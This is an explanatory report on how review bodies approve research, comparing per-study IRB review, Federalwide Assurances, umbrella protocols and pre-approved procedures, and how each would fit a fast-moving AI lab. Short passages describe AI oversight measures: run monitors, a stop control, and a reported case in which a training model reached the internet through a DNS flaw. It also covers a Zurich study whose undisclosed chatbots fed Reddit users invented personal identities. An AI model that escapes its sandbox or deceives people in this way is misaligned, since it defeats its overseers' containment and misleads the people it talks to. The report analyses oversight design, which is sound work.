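# Standing Programme Approvals and Per-Experiment Review for AI Research

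## What can be approved, and for how long

In research oversight, a committee, a regulator or an in-house reviewer usually reads a description of the work before it starts, then approves it, asks for changes or refuses. The reviewer can do this for every experiment, or can give a standing approval, a single decision that lets many later experiments go ahead within stated limits. Medicine, biology, nuclear power and aviation have long used such approvals. Artificial intelligence (AI) research has much less experience with them, and its experiments follow one another quickly.

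An ordinary machine learning team might start 200 jobs in a month. Most are training runs, which adjust a model's internal numbers to make it better at some task. The rest are evaluations, which test what a trained model can do. One job might repeat last week's run with a single setting changed. Another might train a model to find security holes in software, inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that is supposed to have no route to the internet. Hardly anyone would want the same paperwork for both, so it matters exactly what the reviewer approves.

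### Five units of approval

The thing a reviewer says yes to is the unit of approval. This team's reviewer has five candidates, from the smallest up:

- One experiment. The reviewer reads the plan for a single job: this model, this data, this scoring rule, these machines.
- A template. The reviewer approves a form with blanks in it, such as "train a model below this size on data from this list", and any job that fits the blanks may run.
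- A programme. The approval covers a line of research, say a year's work on teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, including jobs that nobody has thought of yet.
- A facility. For a machine learning team this is the computing environment, with its sandbox, network limits, access rights and logs. Whatever runs inside inherits the approval.
- An organisation. The reviewer examines the company's safety procedures and the people who run them, and leaves the company to apply them to each job.

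With each step up, the reviewer knows less about any particular job and relies more on the written limits. Administrative lawyers use a simpler version of this scale. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes specific permits, which an agency tailors to one applicant's proposed action after gathering the facts, from general permits, which define a broad category of activity for no particular applicant. Legal Planet's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* (2014) explains that the two are ends of a spectrum, and that a general permit moves the agency's work to the start more than it reduces it. *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes permits similarly and also covers hybrids of the two.

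AI companies already mix units of approval. After a security incident in July 2026 that involved its models and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused much of the work in its research clusters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described two ways for that work to resume. OpenAI assessed some workloads individually before letting them restart, so the unit was the workload. Many others had to wait until engineers had moved them to upgraded environments, and for those the environment had to pass.

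The case for approving a whole organisation starts with the difficulty of defining anything smaller. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that a law on frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They were writing about whom a statute should cover, not what a reviewer should approve, but one difficulty they raised applies to both. Training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier saved copy, so a rule that counts the computing power used to train a model has to specify whether the repeated stretch counts twice. A reviewer of single experiments would similarly have to decide whether a restart is a new experiment. Organisations are easier to count, but a reviewer who approves one does not see the particular work being done, and Ball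 and Ramakrishnan do allow for requirements on particular models within a law that covers developers.

### Why one application per study fits badly

The best-known reviewer of single studies is the institutional review board (IRB), the US committee for research on human subjects. Congress laid the basis for the system in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The Department of Health and Human Services sets out the present rules in its *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse. Before approving a study, it must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, and that people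 will give informed consent. A single experienced reviewer can review low-risk studies in listed categories, and some kinds of research are exempt.

An IRB's "study" is already a bundle, since one application covers every session with every participant. The bundle holds together because the researchers can write down the procedure in advance and then repeat it. They may not change it until the board has approved the change, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. The machine learning team works the other way round: Tuesday's job depends on what Monday's showed, and the procedure is the thing that varies. Under IRB rules nearly every job would be an amendment or a fresh application. (IRBs have a partial remedy of their own in the umbrella protocol, one application that covers a group of similar studies.)

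Waiting for approval makes the mismatch worse. IFP, a US think tank that campaigns for letting researchers choose their review board, cites an influenza vaccine trial in which sites that used a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for other sites. In 81 days the team would have started more than 500 jobs. A vaccine trial across many hospitals is demanding to review, and IFP also reports an independent board's estimate of about seven days for a simple study of stored samples. But the team would still start more than 40 jobs in a week, and a team that chooses each job based on the last result cannot queue them all in advance.

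IRBs are a poor match for AI research in subject as well as pace. They look at direct effects on the people studied, and have historically been rare in computer science, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Under the federal rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) adds that data projects are often exempt from IRB review and that IRBs are not designed for the long-term monitoring that deployed AI requires. A reviewer of AI research could therefore adopt the IRB's procedure only after replacing most of the questions IRBs ask.

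### The parts of a standing approval

Any approval that covers more than a single experiment needs an approved scope, with written limits on methods, materials or models, risk level, setting and duration. Some scopes are easy to check, largely with a tape measure and a map. One example is Nationwide Permit 13, a US Army Corps of Engineers general permit for structures that protect shorelines. The law article *General Permits* described it as mostly covering bulkheads (retaining walls) less than 500 feet long and less than about three feet wide that did not disturb wetlands or marsh.

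AI also offers measurable limits, but they can be poor indicators of danger. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which owed their strength partly to extra computation while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan judged that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A standing approval for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would therefore have covered it.

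Change triggers are the listed changes that take work outside the scope and require a new review. For the team, sensible triggers might be a more capable starting model, a new tool such as web access, or a move to different machines. Even IRBs, which require review of almost any change, disagree about where to set them. The federal rule eases this slightly by letting one reviewer approve a minor change, though only the full board can refuse one. Relias Media's *Balancing act* reported a university's plan to go further and let researchers make minor modifications without asking first. Looser triggers risk scope drift, in which many small changes, none large enough to set off a trigger, add up to work the reviewer never agreed to.

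Some classes of experiment, the reserved categories, should always need their own review, however well a standing approval is written. The team's job on finding security holes is an obvious candidate. A company can also ban a class of experiment for a set period, so that no reviewer can approve it. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic defined this class by the model and the purpose of the work, not by the size of the job.

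Screening is a short check of whether a planned job falls within the scope. It covers much less than a review does, so it can keep up with 200 jobs a month. The screener, often the researcher who wants to run the job, decides whether a reviewer is told about it, so an out-of-scope job can go unreviewed without anyone noticing. Software can do some of the screening, such as refusing to start a job with an unlisted model, but a limit such as "not aimed at attack capabilities" is hard to check automatically.

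Under HHS's rule, how long an approval lasts depends on the type of review. A study that needs the full board comes back for review at least once a year, while one that qualifies for the single-reviewer route normally needs no further scheduled review. Fixed dates suit work that changes slowly, but AI developers can tie expiry to an event instead. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders, so approval for research in effect does not cover use by employees.

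Withdrawal is the power to end an approval early. An IRB can suspend or terminate a study that departs from the IRB's requirements or that has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. When an approval covers a larger unit, such as an environment, withdrawing it halts every job in that environment, including those that caused no problems. Withdrawal is therefore the strongest protection in a standing approval, but also the one a reviewer will be most reluctant to use.

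### Size and timing are separate questions

Arguments about review often confuse how much work each approval covers with whether review comes before or after the work. Carl Schneider, a law professor and fierce critic of IRBs, calls their method "event licensing". In *Research Censorship on Campus*, a largely sympathetic review of Schneider's book in New Rambler Review, George Annas relays Schneider's complaint that the method is "gruesomely inefficient". A standing approval would answer the objection to reviewing each event separately, but researchers would still need permission before the first experiment. Someone who objects to prior permission itself wants something else, such as audits or penalties after the fact.

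The two can also vary independently inside one company. Help Net Security reported that by August 2026, OpenAI had automated monitors on all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial, error and reward) and evaluations that used tools, for models above a set capability. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, the company expected them to pause the activity. This system monitors individual jobs closely while they run, without requiring approval for each. A company can therefore approve work in large units and still scrutinise individual experiments. The rest of this section considers the size of approvals given before work begins.

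### One mistake or many

The size of the unit also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose, as an invented example, that every review has a 5% chance of error, where an error means clearing a job that a better-informed reviewer would have stopped. With 200 independent reviews, one per job, the expected number of wrongly cleared jobs is 200 × 0.05 = 10. With one standing approval that has the same 5% chance of being wrong for all 200 jobs, the expected number is also 0.05 × 200 = 10, but the approval wrongly clears either all 200 jobs or none.

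| Invented example | 200 separate reviews | One standing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong clearances | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong clearance | about 1 in 28,500 | 19 in 20 |
| Chance that all 200 are wrong | practically nil | 1 in 20 |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from 10) | about 3 | about 44 |

The difference matters when harm is irreversible. Suppose every wrongly cleared job leaks private data for good, and nobody finds out until the month is over. A company might survive ten leaks but not 200, in which case it should prefer separate reviews even though the average number of leaks is the same. But if a single bad job is enough for a disaster, the standing approval is safer, because it carries a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, while 200 separate reviews at 5% make one almost certain. Both risks are too high, so jobs of that kind belong in a reserved category,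 with a review careful enough to push the 5% far down.

The 1-in-20 chance of losing all 200 jobs disappears if the jobs run one after another, the first failure is noticed at once, and the reviewer then withdraws the standing approval. A wrong approval then produces only one bad job. If the failure takes 20 jobs to notice, a wrong approval produces 20 bad jobs, or an average of one across all approvals, since 95% contain no error. Separate reviews gain less from early warning because their mistakes are unrelated, so catching one is little help in finding the other nine.

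All of this assumes that someone notices the failure and can act on it. Acting can be fast. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language report, describes an OpenAI control that cuts off further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. Noticing the failure is harder, and 200 jobs running side by side may all finish before the first warning.

The example flatters separate reviews in one respect, which is the word "independent". One committee with one form and one set of beliefs will tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. If any two reviews have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the number of wrong clearances among n reviews with error chance p is

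n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ].

With n = 200 and p = 0.05, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 14. Shared equipment has the same effect. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a flaw in the configuration of DNS (the system that turns web names into addresses), and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A reviewer who had read every job plan separately, but assumed each time that the network was isolated, would in effect have made one decision about the network and applied it to every job.

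## Institutional assurances for human subjects research

A US hospital that wants to spend federal money on research with human subjects needs both an IRB's approval of the study and an institutional assurance, which is a written promise to the government to follow the rules. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces those rules, accepts only one kind, the Federalwide Assurance (FWA). According to OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*, institutions held 12,533 active FWAs in February 2025. OHRP approves the organisation as a whole, without reading any study plans.

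### Filing an assurance

Suppose the hospital wins an HHS grant to compare two treatments for back pain. It needs an FWA if it is "engaged" in research that the rules do not exempt. HHS says an institution is generally engaged when its staff or students collect data by dealing with subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them, or ask for their consent. An institution that receives the grant directly also counts as engaged, even if another institution's staff do all the work with subjects.

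The hospital, not its IRB, files the form online. The current version, OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, has eight items. Four collect names and contact details, and OHRP fills in the eighth. The other three state when the assurance applies and commit the hospital to following OHRP's terms and using only IRBs registered with OHRP. The hospital's main commitment under OHRP's *Terms of the Federalwide Assurance for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2025) is to obey the Common Rule, the human subjects rule that about 20 federal departments and agencies follow. For research that HHS conducts or supports, the hospital must also follow extra rules on pregnant women, newborns, prisoners and children. It may use another organisation's IRB if the two organisations record which of them is responsible for what.

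A senior official must sign the assurance. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance Instructions* lists a president, chief executive, provost or dean among its examples. HHS wants a senior signatory partly to encourage an ethical culture from the top, and partly so that the signatory can authorise administrative or legal action if something goes wrong. It advises against choosing a member of the IRB. By signing, the official accepts that false statements could invalidate the assurance and lead to legal action. The hospital also names a human protections administrator, who is OHRP's main contact.

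OHRP checks that the form is complete, signed and dated. According to HHS, approval means only that the institution has submitted the documents that make up its commitment, not that OHRP has found it to be complying with the rules. OHRP expects about 13,000 submissions a year and estimates the federal cost of reviewing them at $400,000, or roughly $31 each, which is too little to pay for site visits.

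The approval lasts five years. The hospital must update it within 90 days if its legal name, signatory or administrator changes, and any accepted update starts a new five-year period. A change in the hospital's research does not require an update, so a hospital that had only ever run questionnaires could begin testing new drugs without telling OHRP through its FWA.

### An IRB still reviews each study

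Even with an approved Federalwide Assurance (FWA), the hospital needs an institutional review board (IRB) to review its back-pain study before it can enrol patients. An IRB must also review every later study that is not exempt. The FWA, which HHS describes as "not project specific", covers all the hospital's federally supported studies but does not authorise any of them to start. It adds a layer of oversight above the IRB without reducing the IRB's work.

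The FWA is therefore an unusual standing approval, since it only makes the institution eligible to seek a decision on each study. Federal agencies use OHRP's records to confirm that an institution holds an FWA before the institution spends award money on non-exempt research. For the machine learning team with 200 jobs a month, an equivalent system would require one form every five years and still require 200 reviews a month.

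The extra layer does allow someone to check the IRB's work. An IRB that skips part of its job is unlikely to report itself, and reading its individual decisions may not reveal what it never looked at. *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, describes a case in which complaints about one study exposed a fault in how the institution reviewed research. Some people had complained that researchers contacted them many times after they refused to join the study. Federal investigators found that the IRB had never reviewed the study's recruitment procedures, which included a document on how to persuade reluctant people to enrol.

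### From project assurances to a 20-minute form

Until 2000 the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), OHRP's predecessor within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), handled several types of assurance. Large research institutions typically held a multiple project assurance, which the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) described as an agreement with the federal government in which the institution pledged compliance. Small organisations usually had to file a single project assurance, in addition to their IRB applications, for every HHS grant, contract or cooperative agreement that supported human subjects research.

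In these older assurances, institutions promised to follow the rules and set out their policies and procedures for doing so, which gave OPRR something to examine. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) found that OPRR "focuses almost entirely on upfront assurances" and called for a revamp of the process. NIH particularly liked the idea of reducing the assurance to little more than an attestation, because OPRR could then spend more time on education and on assessing how institutions performed.

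HHS moved the office, now called OHRP, out of NIH in 2000, and within six months it began streamlining assurances. The Federalwide Assurance (FWA) replaced all the earlier types. HHS's *Supporting Statement for the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*, written around 2008, described the earlier types as more complicated and burdensome, and noted that small organisations no longer needed a separate assurance for each award. At that time, institutions had to renew their FWA every three years, because HHS expected that a longer gap would leave it with out-of-date information. By 2017 OHRP had extended the period to five years.

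OHRP shortened the form again in March 2026. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) had listed four planned changes, all of which appear in the new form:

| What OHRP removed | Why |
|---|---|
| The institution's statement of ethical principles | The revised Common Rule no longer requires it |
| The list of IRBs that would review the research | The revised rule no longer requires it; institutions now promise to use only registered IRBs |
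| The option for US institutions to extend the assurance to all their non-exempt human subjects research, whoever paid for it | The Common Rule never required OHRP to offer it |
| The procedural standards that non-US institutions had to name | To simplify the form |

The last change did more to remove confusion than to reduce protection. The old form let a foreign institution name another standard, such as Canada's, but HHS still applied the US rules to the institution's HHS-funded research unless officials had found the other standard equivalent.

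OHRP also trimmed the accompanying terms. The 2017 version, OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects*, committed institutions to having written procedures for reporting unexpected problems and to giving their IRBs enough staff and meeting space. The new terms omit both. Both duties remain in the Common Rule, which institutions still promise to follow, so their obligations are much the same, though the terms spell out fewer of them.

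OHRP estimates that the form now takes 20 minutes instead of 30, and that institutions will spend 9,710 fewer hours a year on it. The new form accounts for only about 2,200 of those hours, at ten minutes saved on each of 13,000 submissions. Most of the rest comes from OHRP's lower estimate of how often institutions file.

Ending the option to cover all research had the largest effect on oversight. Institutions called choosing this option "checking the box". If a university had checked the box, OHRP could investigate its privately funded studies as well as its federal ones. OHRP can no longer investigate the privately funded studies through the FWA, although the university may keep applying the same standards as its own policy. Some state laws also depended on whether an institution had checked the box. CITI Program's *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)* gives Virginia as an example.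 OHRP said it had delayed the change so that institutions could work with their state legislatures.

A Federalwide Assurance (FWA) now covers research based on who supports it, regardless of risk. It can cover a low-risk federally supported study but not a riskier private one, although Food and Drug Administration rules or state law may still apply to the private study. Using the same rule for AI would leave a large gap in coverage, because frontier developers pay for most of their own experiments.

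Some people in the field see an opportunity to sort studies by risk instead. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) described a plan by a private committee, made up mostly of former federal advisers, for studies that federal rules do not cover. Under the plan, an IRB's office could approve minimal-risk studies administratively, without working through the Common Rule's categories. Eric Mah, who presented part of the plan, said anything above minimal risk should still go to the full board, even without federal funding, which would in effect make those studies a reserved category. Molly Klote, a former OHRP director, supported the idea but warned that administrative approval must not become a rubber stamp. She wanted institutions to use the time saved to monitor high-risk studies after approval.

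### When the government withdraws approval

Suspending an assurance stops research across an institution, and OPRR became much more willing to use that power in the late 1990s. According to the inspector general, it investigated only one institution on site between April 1997 and May 1998. From June 1998 to March 2000, it investigated ten on site and reviewed documents from more than 140 others. It required seven institutions to suspend some or all of their federally funded research.

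OPRR's best-known suspension came in May 1999, when it suspended Duke University Medical Center's assurance over failings in the center's IRB system. It lifted the suspension within days, once Duke had agreed to corrections. In July 2001 OHRP suspended most federally supported human research at Johns Hopkins University, weeks after Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study there. That suspension also ended within days, on the condition that Hopkins carry out a corrective plan, including new IRB review of existing studies.

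Both suspensions also halted studies with no known faults, because a faulty IRB casts doubt on everything it has approved. This disruption helps explain why the suspensions were so short. A few days is too little time to re-examine a large hospital's research, so in practice the government used each suspension to force the institution to produce a plan, and left most of the repair work until after research had restarted.

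The threat of suspension reached researchers well beyond the institutions that OPRR suspended. The inspector general credited OPRR's actions at major medical centres with drawing researchers' attention nationwide to the quality of IRB oversight. The inspector general called this a "sentinel effect" but did not measure how much behaviour changed.

### Are assurances only paper promises?

Critics can object that OHRP approves an institution on its own word, and a 1998 inquiry by the HHS Office of Inspector General found cases that support this criticism. In one medical device trial, researchers implanted the device in three times as many people as the IRB had approved. Another project continued for six weeks after the IRB suspended it. Neither signed assurances nor IRB approval prevented these violations, and the office found that IRBs' continuing review of approved studies consisted almost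 entirely of paperwork. The office said it was not claiming widespread abuse, and it had looked for weaknesses in the system without auditing individual IRBs.

Later enforcement records also show that an institution could hold an assurance and still break the rules repeatedly. Relias Media's *Common compliance problems* reported on a review of the compliance letters that federal officials sent to 155 institutions between October 1998 and June 2002. Officials cited 142 of them for at least one breach and made 1,120 citations in all. Because officials mostly investigated after complaints, these institutions were probably worse than average, so the figures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for all institutions with an assurance.

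Defenders of assurances can answer that an assurance is legally useful even when nobody has checked it. The institution cannot plead ignorance of rules its president agreed to, or claim that a breach was the researcher's failing alone. OHRP knows whom to call, and that person's superior has the authority to stop the work. These advantages are real, but they mostly matter after something has gone wrong. An FWA is good evidence of who is responsible but very poor evidence that the research is safe. The same distinction matters for the safety frameworks in which AI developers state their own commitments.

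The inspector general wanted officials to check that researchers were submitting their studies for review and then keeping to what the IRB had approved. It was not asking for a more detailed assurance. Two associations, representing medical colleges and IRB professionals, objected that more active checking by IRBs could damage the trust between them and researchers. The device trial is a strong argument against relying on trust alone, because nobody could have learned from the approved plan how many people had received the implant.

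NIH supported a shorter assurance in 1998 so that officials could spend more time assessing performance. The form is now very short, but OHRP has fewer people to assess performance. According to Report on Research Compliance in January 2026, the office had lost staff, including its director, since layoffs and a hiring freeze the previous spring. If inspections also decline, officials will be less likely to check whether institutions keep their assurances, and protection will depend mostly on the IRB's review of each study.

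## Umbrella protocols and pre-approved procedures

US universities differ on whether each study under an umbrella protocol, a single IRB application that covers several studies, still needs individual review. Stanford University's *Non-Medical IRB Umbrella Protocol* and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Umbrella & Outcomes Protocols* let a lab add studies that keep to the approved populations and procedures. The University of Utah's *Exemption Umbrella Protocols* gives researchers with exempt studies similar freedom. But Florida State University's *Umbrella Research Projects*, the University of Iowa's rules (2022) and the University of Kentucky's *Umbrella Protocol for Minimal Risk Record Review Guidance* (2026) require researchers to submit every new sub-study to the IRB as a change to the umbrella protocol.

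Several of these universities limit umbrella protocols to minimal-risk research, whose risks are no greater than those of daily life or a routine medical or psychological examination.

| University | Eligible risk | What unites the studies | Does the IRB review each one? | Changes that need an amendment | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Low enough for the single-reviewer route | One topic in one lab | Not if it stays within the approved procedures | New populations or procedures, much longer studies, changes to the consent form | Five years, with annual review |
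| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Generally minimal | Hypothesis, investigators, data set and similar design | No; the lead researcher or a committee can check that it fits | As at Stanford, plus a new lead researcher | No fixed term, but the IRB can require a new application |
| University of Utah | Exempt research only | Similar purpose and the same exemption category | No | New investigators or sponsors, or a change of exemption category | None |
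| Florida State University | No single ceiling; health-related interventions excluded | A shared research objective | Yes | Every new or altered sub-study | Generally none |
| University of Iowa | Minimal | A common pattern, followed by several researchers | Yes | Every sub-project added or removed | No fixed term; continuing or two-yearly review |
| University of Kentucky | Minimal; reviews of records only | The umbrella's objective or area of medicine | Yes | Every sub-study, and new sources of data | No fixed term; annual administrative review |

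### What replaces the review of each study

Florida State University's arrangement would save the machine learning team very little work. The university asks for only general information about the umbrella protocol, but then asks for a protocol similar to an ordinary IRB protocol for each sub-study, so the team would file 200 amendments a month instead of 200 applications.

Federal funding probably explains more of the disagreement than risk does. The University of Kentucky says it must review each sub-study to meet federal requirements. Stanford and Wisconsin tell researchers to submit federally funded projects separately, and Utah's umbrellas cover only exempt research. All three therefore exclude the studies that federal rules restrict most. Kentucky and Iowa require individual review even when the risk is low. The Common Rule does not cover a company's ordinary training runs, so the company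 could choose either approach.

Universities that skip the review rely on records instead. At Wisconsin, the lead researcher keeps a list of projects for the IRB to inspect. Stanford requires a yearly status update on every study. The University of Utah requires a log and an annual report that gives each project's aims, procedures, investigators and number of participants. Its IRB also audits every new umbrella within two years. Auditors often found that people had joined projects before being added to the umbrella. Utah checks for conflicts of interest when people are added by amendment, so some people had worked without that check. Utah does not publish how often this happened.

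Some of the rules also guard against scope drift. Wisconsin's IRB can require a new application once an umbrella has been changed many times. Kentucky forbids lead researchers to run more sub-studies than they can supervise, and its IRB can set a cap. Utah does not let researchers put only part of a project under an umbrella. If a team needs to search medical records to find patients for a clinical trial, the search belongs in the trial's application, even though it would be exempt by itself. A similar rule would stop the machine learning team from collecting attack code under an approval for routine data processing and then applying separately to train a model on it.

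### Why a shared method is not enough

Stanford University does not allow an umbrella protocol to cover all research that uses one method, such as interviews, across several topics. It does not explain why, but it requires enough detail for the IRB to assess the risks, and naming the method rarely provides that. For example, an interview about childhood abuse is far more likely to cause distress than one about bus routes, even if both follow the same procedure.

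An umbrella protocol for "all fine-tuning experiments" would have this fault too. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. The same code and machines could be used to teach a model to answer customers politely or to write working attacks on software, so a reviewer who approved the method would have approved both. A scope modelled on Stanford's would specify the topic and the team. For AI, it would also need to specify the starting model and the training data, because these largely determine what the finished model can do.

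The University of Iowa's umbrella protocols are for several researchers whose projects follow a common pattern. The university does not accept one for a single researcher who plans to repeat a study in waves with slight changes. Much of the machine learning team's work looks like this excluded case, since one person may run the same job thirty times with different settings. That work fits better under a single study whose approved procedure includes a range for each setting.

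### Kentucky's line between using AI and building it

The University of Kentucky revised its guidance in July 2026, and it now has a clause on AI. Researchers may use AI tools in record reviews on four conditions:

- The IRB has approved the umbrella for that use, such as summarising records or picking out variables.
- University policy permits it.
- The work remains a minimal-risk record review.
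- Nobody enters identifiable information into a platform that keeps it, trains on it or otherwise uses it for the provider's own purposes.

Kentucky requires a separate application for developing, training, testing or validating new AI models, because it considers this work beyond the objective of a record review.

Suppose a doctor at Kentucky wants to know whether a blood-pressure drug makes older patients fall more often. She is already on the staff of an umbrella protocol that covers the drug's side effects and allows AI tools. She first reads some records to see whether nurses write down falls. Kentucky treats this as exploration, so she needs no amendment, although the privacy rules still apply. Once she has a defined question and plans to publish the answer, she has a sub-study, and the IRB must approve it before she starts the record review.

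She then has an approved language model mark every fall mentioned in 5,000 sets of notes, which is still within the umbrella. The model misses falls that nurses recorded in abbreviations, so she rewrites its instructions and compares the new results with notes she marked by hand. The clause does not mention instructions. Her comparison is a kind of testing, but the model is not new, so she is probably still within the umbrella, though a cautious researcher would ask.

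The results are still poor, so she decides to fine-tune a freely available model on 2,000 of the marked notes. This counts as training, so she needs a separate application, even if she uses the same records, staff and secure server as before. If she later built a model to warn wards which patients were likely to fall, Kentucky's exclusion of products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might also apply.

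Kentucky draws the line more by the purpose of the work than by the risk to patients. Fine-tuning on the hospital's own server might expose patients' information less than sending it to an outside platform, which the clause allows if the platform does not keep or reuse the information. The clause can be defended on the grounds that a trained model outlasts the study and may carry traces of the records into uses that nobody described to the IRB. That is a good reason for further review of any model trained on private data. The University of Wisconsin–Madison has a narrower exclusion, for studies that validate AI that legally counts as a medical device.

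An AI company could not copy Kentucky's line, because nearly all its experiments train or test models and would need separate applications. The company would also have to distinguish between kinds of model development, such as measuring an existing model and making a more capable one.

### Oxford's approved procedures

The University of Oxford's *Approved procedures* sets out standard ways of doing particular kinds of research, including brain scans, experiments with pain, studies that deceive participants, and research in schools. Academics and committee members often write the procedures together, and a committee ratifies each one before publication, according to the university's *Research ethics glossary*. A procedure permits only certain low-risk interventions and may come with a standard consent form or safety questionnaire.

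A researcher who follows a pre-approved procedure still applies for approval, but by a shorter route. The committee's staff or a departmental committee, rather than the full committee, can review the project. The researcher must get approval before making later amendments, unless safety requires immediate action. Oxford says the main purpose of these procedures is to reduce the number of projects that go to committee.

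Many of these templates cover a method, which Stanford does not allow an umbrella protocol to do. The approach works for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) because much of the danger comes from the method. A strong magnet is hazardous to someone with metal in their body whether the study is about memory or music, so the same safety questionnaire works for both. Oxford also reads each application, so it can still catch a worrying topic. In AI research, a standard sandbox is like the MRI scanner because the same network limits are useful for many experiments. Fine-tuning is more like interviewing because so much of the risk depends on the content.

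Templates can also cover nontrivial work. Under Oxford's rules, MRI and magnetic brain stimulation need review by a National Health Service ethics committee unless they follow an approved procedure. Researchers can generally cite only one procedure per project, and must ask before combining two that do not explicitly allow it. An AI company would need the same rule. Its templates for training a model on attack code and for giving a model web access might each be safe, but a job that used both would need its own review.

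In 2023 Oxford's central ethics committee began to examine whether its arrangements suited AI research. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, described a half-day workshop that followed in March 2024, with researchers and committee members from across the university. They concluded that AI did not need its own ethics framework, but did need more flexible and responsive review. One concern was speed, because the best AI technique for a study might change between approval and the start of work. Another was that committees might treat any project that mentioned AI as high-risk, including one that only used a model to turn research findings into art.

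The workshop recommended criteria for telling high-risk from low-risk AI research, a panel of specialist advisers, a register of AI studies, and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change a great deal. Oxford is setting up the panel and the register, and is monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. Rolling review remains vaguely defined, and Kerasidou and colleagues left open whether existing amendments and annual reports would be enough without it. Their conclusions come from a single discussion in which they all took part, so they are useful as informed opinion but cannot show that rolling review catches problems that ordinary review misses.

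### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A disputed University of Zurich study shows how a project can change after a committee has reviewed it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling users that an AI was writing. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments. These came from three versions of the system: a generic one, one fine-tuned on comments that had changed people's minds, and one that tailored its arguments to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the user's past posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. The forum's moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

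#### What the committee saw

Zurich's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences reviewed the study in 2024 as one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The committee knew that the study would put chatbots in online forums. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the university as saying that the committee considered the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that such opinions are recommendations and not legally binding.

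The researchers gave a more favourable account, telling Reddit users that the committee had reviewed and approved their approach and had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. Both accounts could be true, since a committee can accept a study and attach advice to it. But the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not have followed the advice on platform rules without disclosing the AI or getting the moderators' permission.

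#### What reportedly changed

*META*, the moderators' announcement to the forum (CMV Mod Team, 2025), alleged that the researchers had switched during the experiment from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised and fine-tuned ones, without first consulting the committee. The university neither confirmed nor denied this in the statements that The Washington Post and 404 Media quoted. The moderators also said the researchers had pointed to a provision for group applications, which lets researchers apply before settling the details of every study.

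The University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the ethics committee's rules of procedure, allows one application to cover a group of related studies for up to 48 months. Applicants describe the methods and materials in as much detail as they have at the time and answer a checklist of ethical questions. If a later change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question where they previously did, they should submit a change application.

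A yes-or-no checklist can miss a change that makes an already declared ethical issue more serious. Suppose the Zurich team had answered "yes" to a question about deceiving participants. Switching from an undisclosed chatbot to one that invented a history of sexual abuse would not change that answer, so it would not trigger a new review. A question about collecting personal data might still have triggered one because of the profiling. Whether the researchers broke the rule on changes therefore depends on the checklist's questions and their original answers, as well as on the disputed switch.

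Even if the moderators are right about the switch, scope drift explains only part of what went wrong. It could account for the profiling and the tailored arguments, but the project the committee reviewed already included the plan to use chatbots in forums. Users would have argued with an undisclosed AI under either plan, so even a perfect change trigger would not have prevented that. The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked, and that even a well-designed study of this kind would be unethical.

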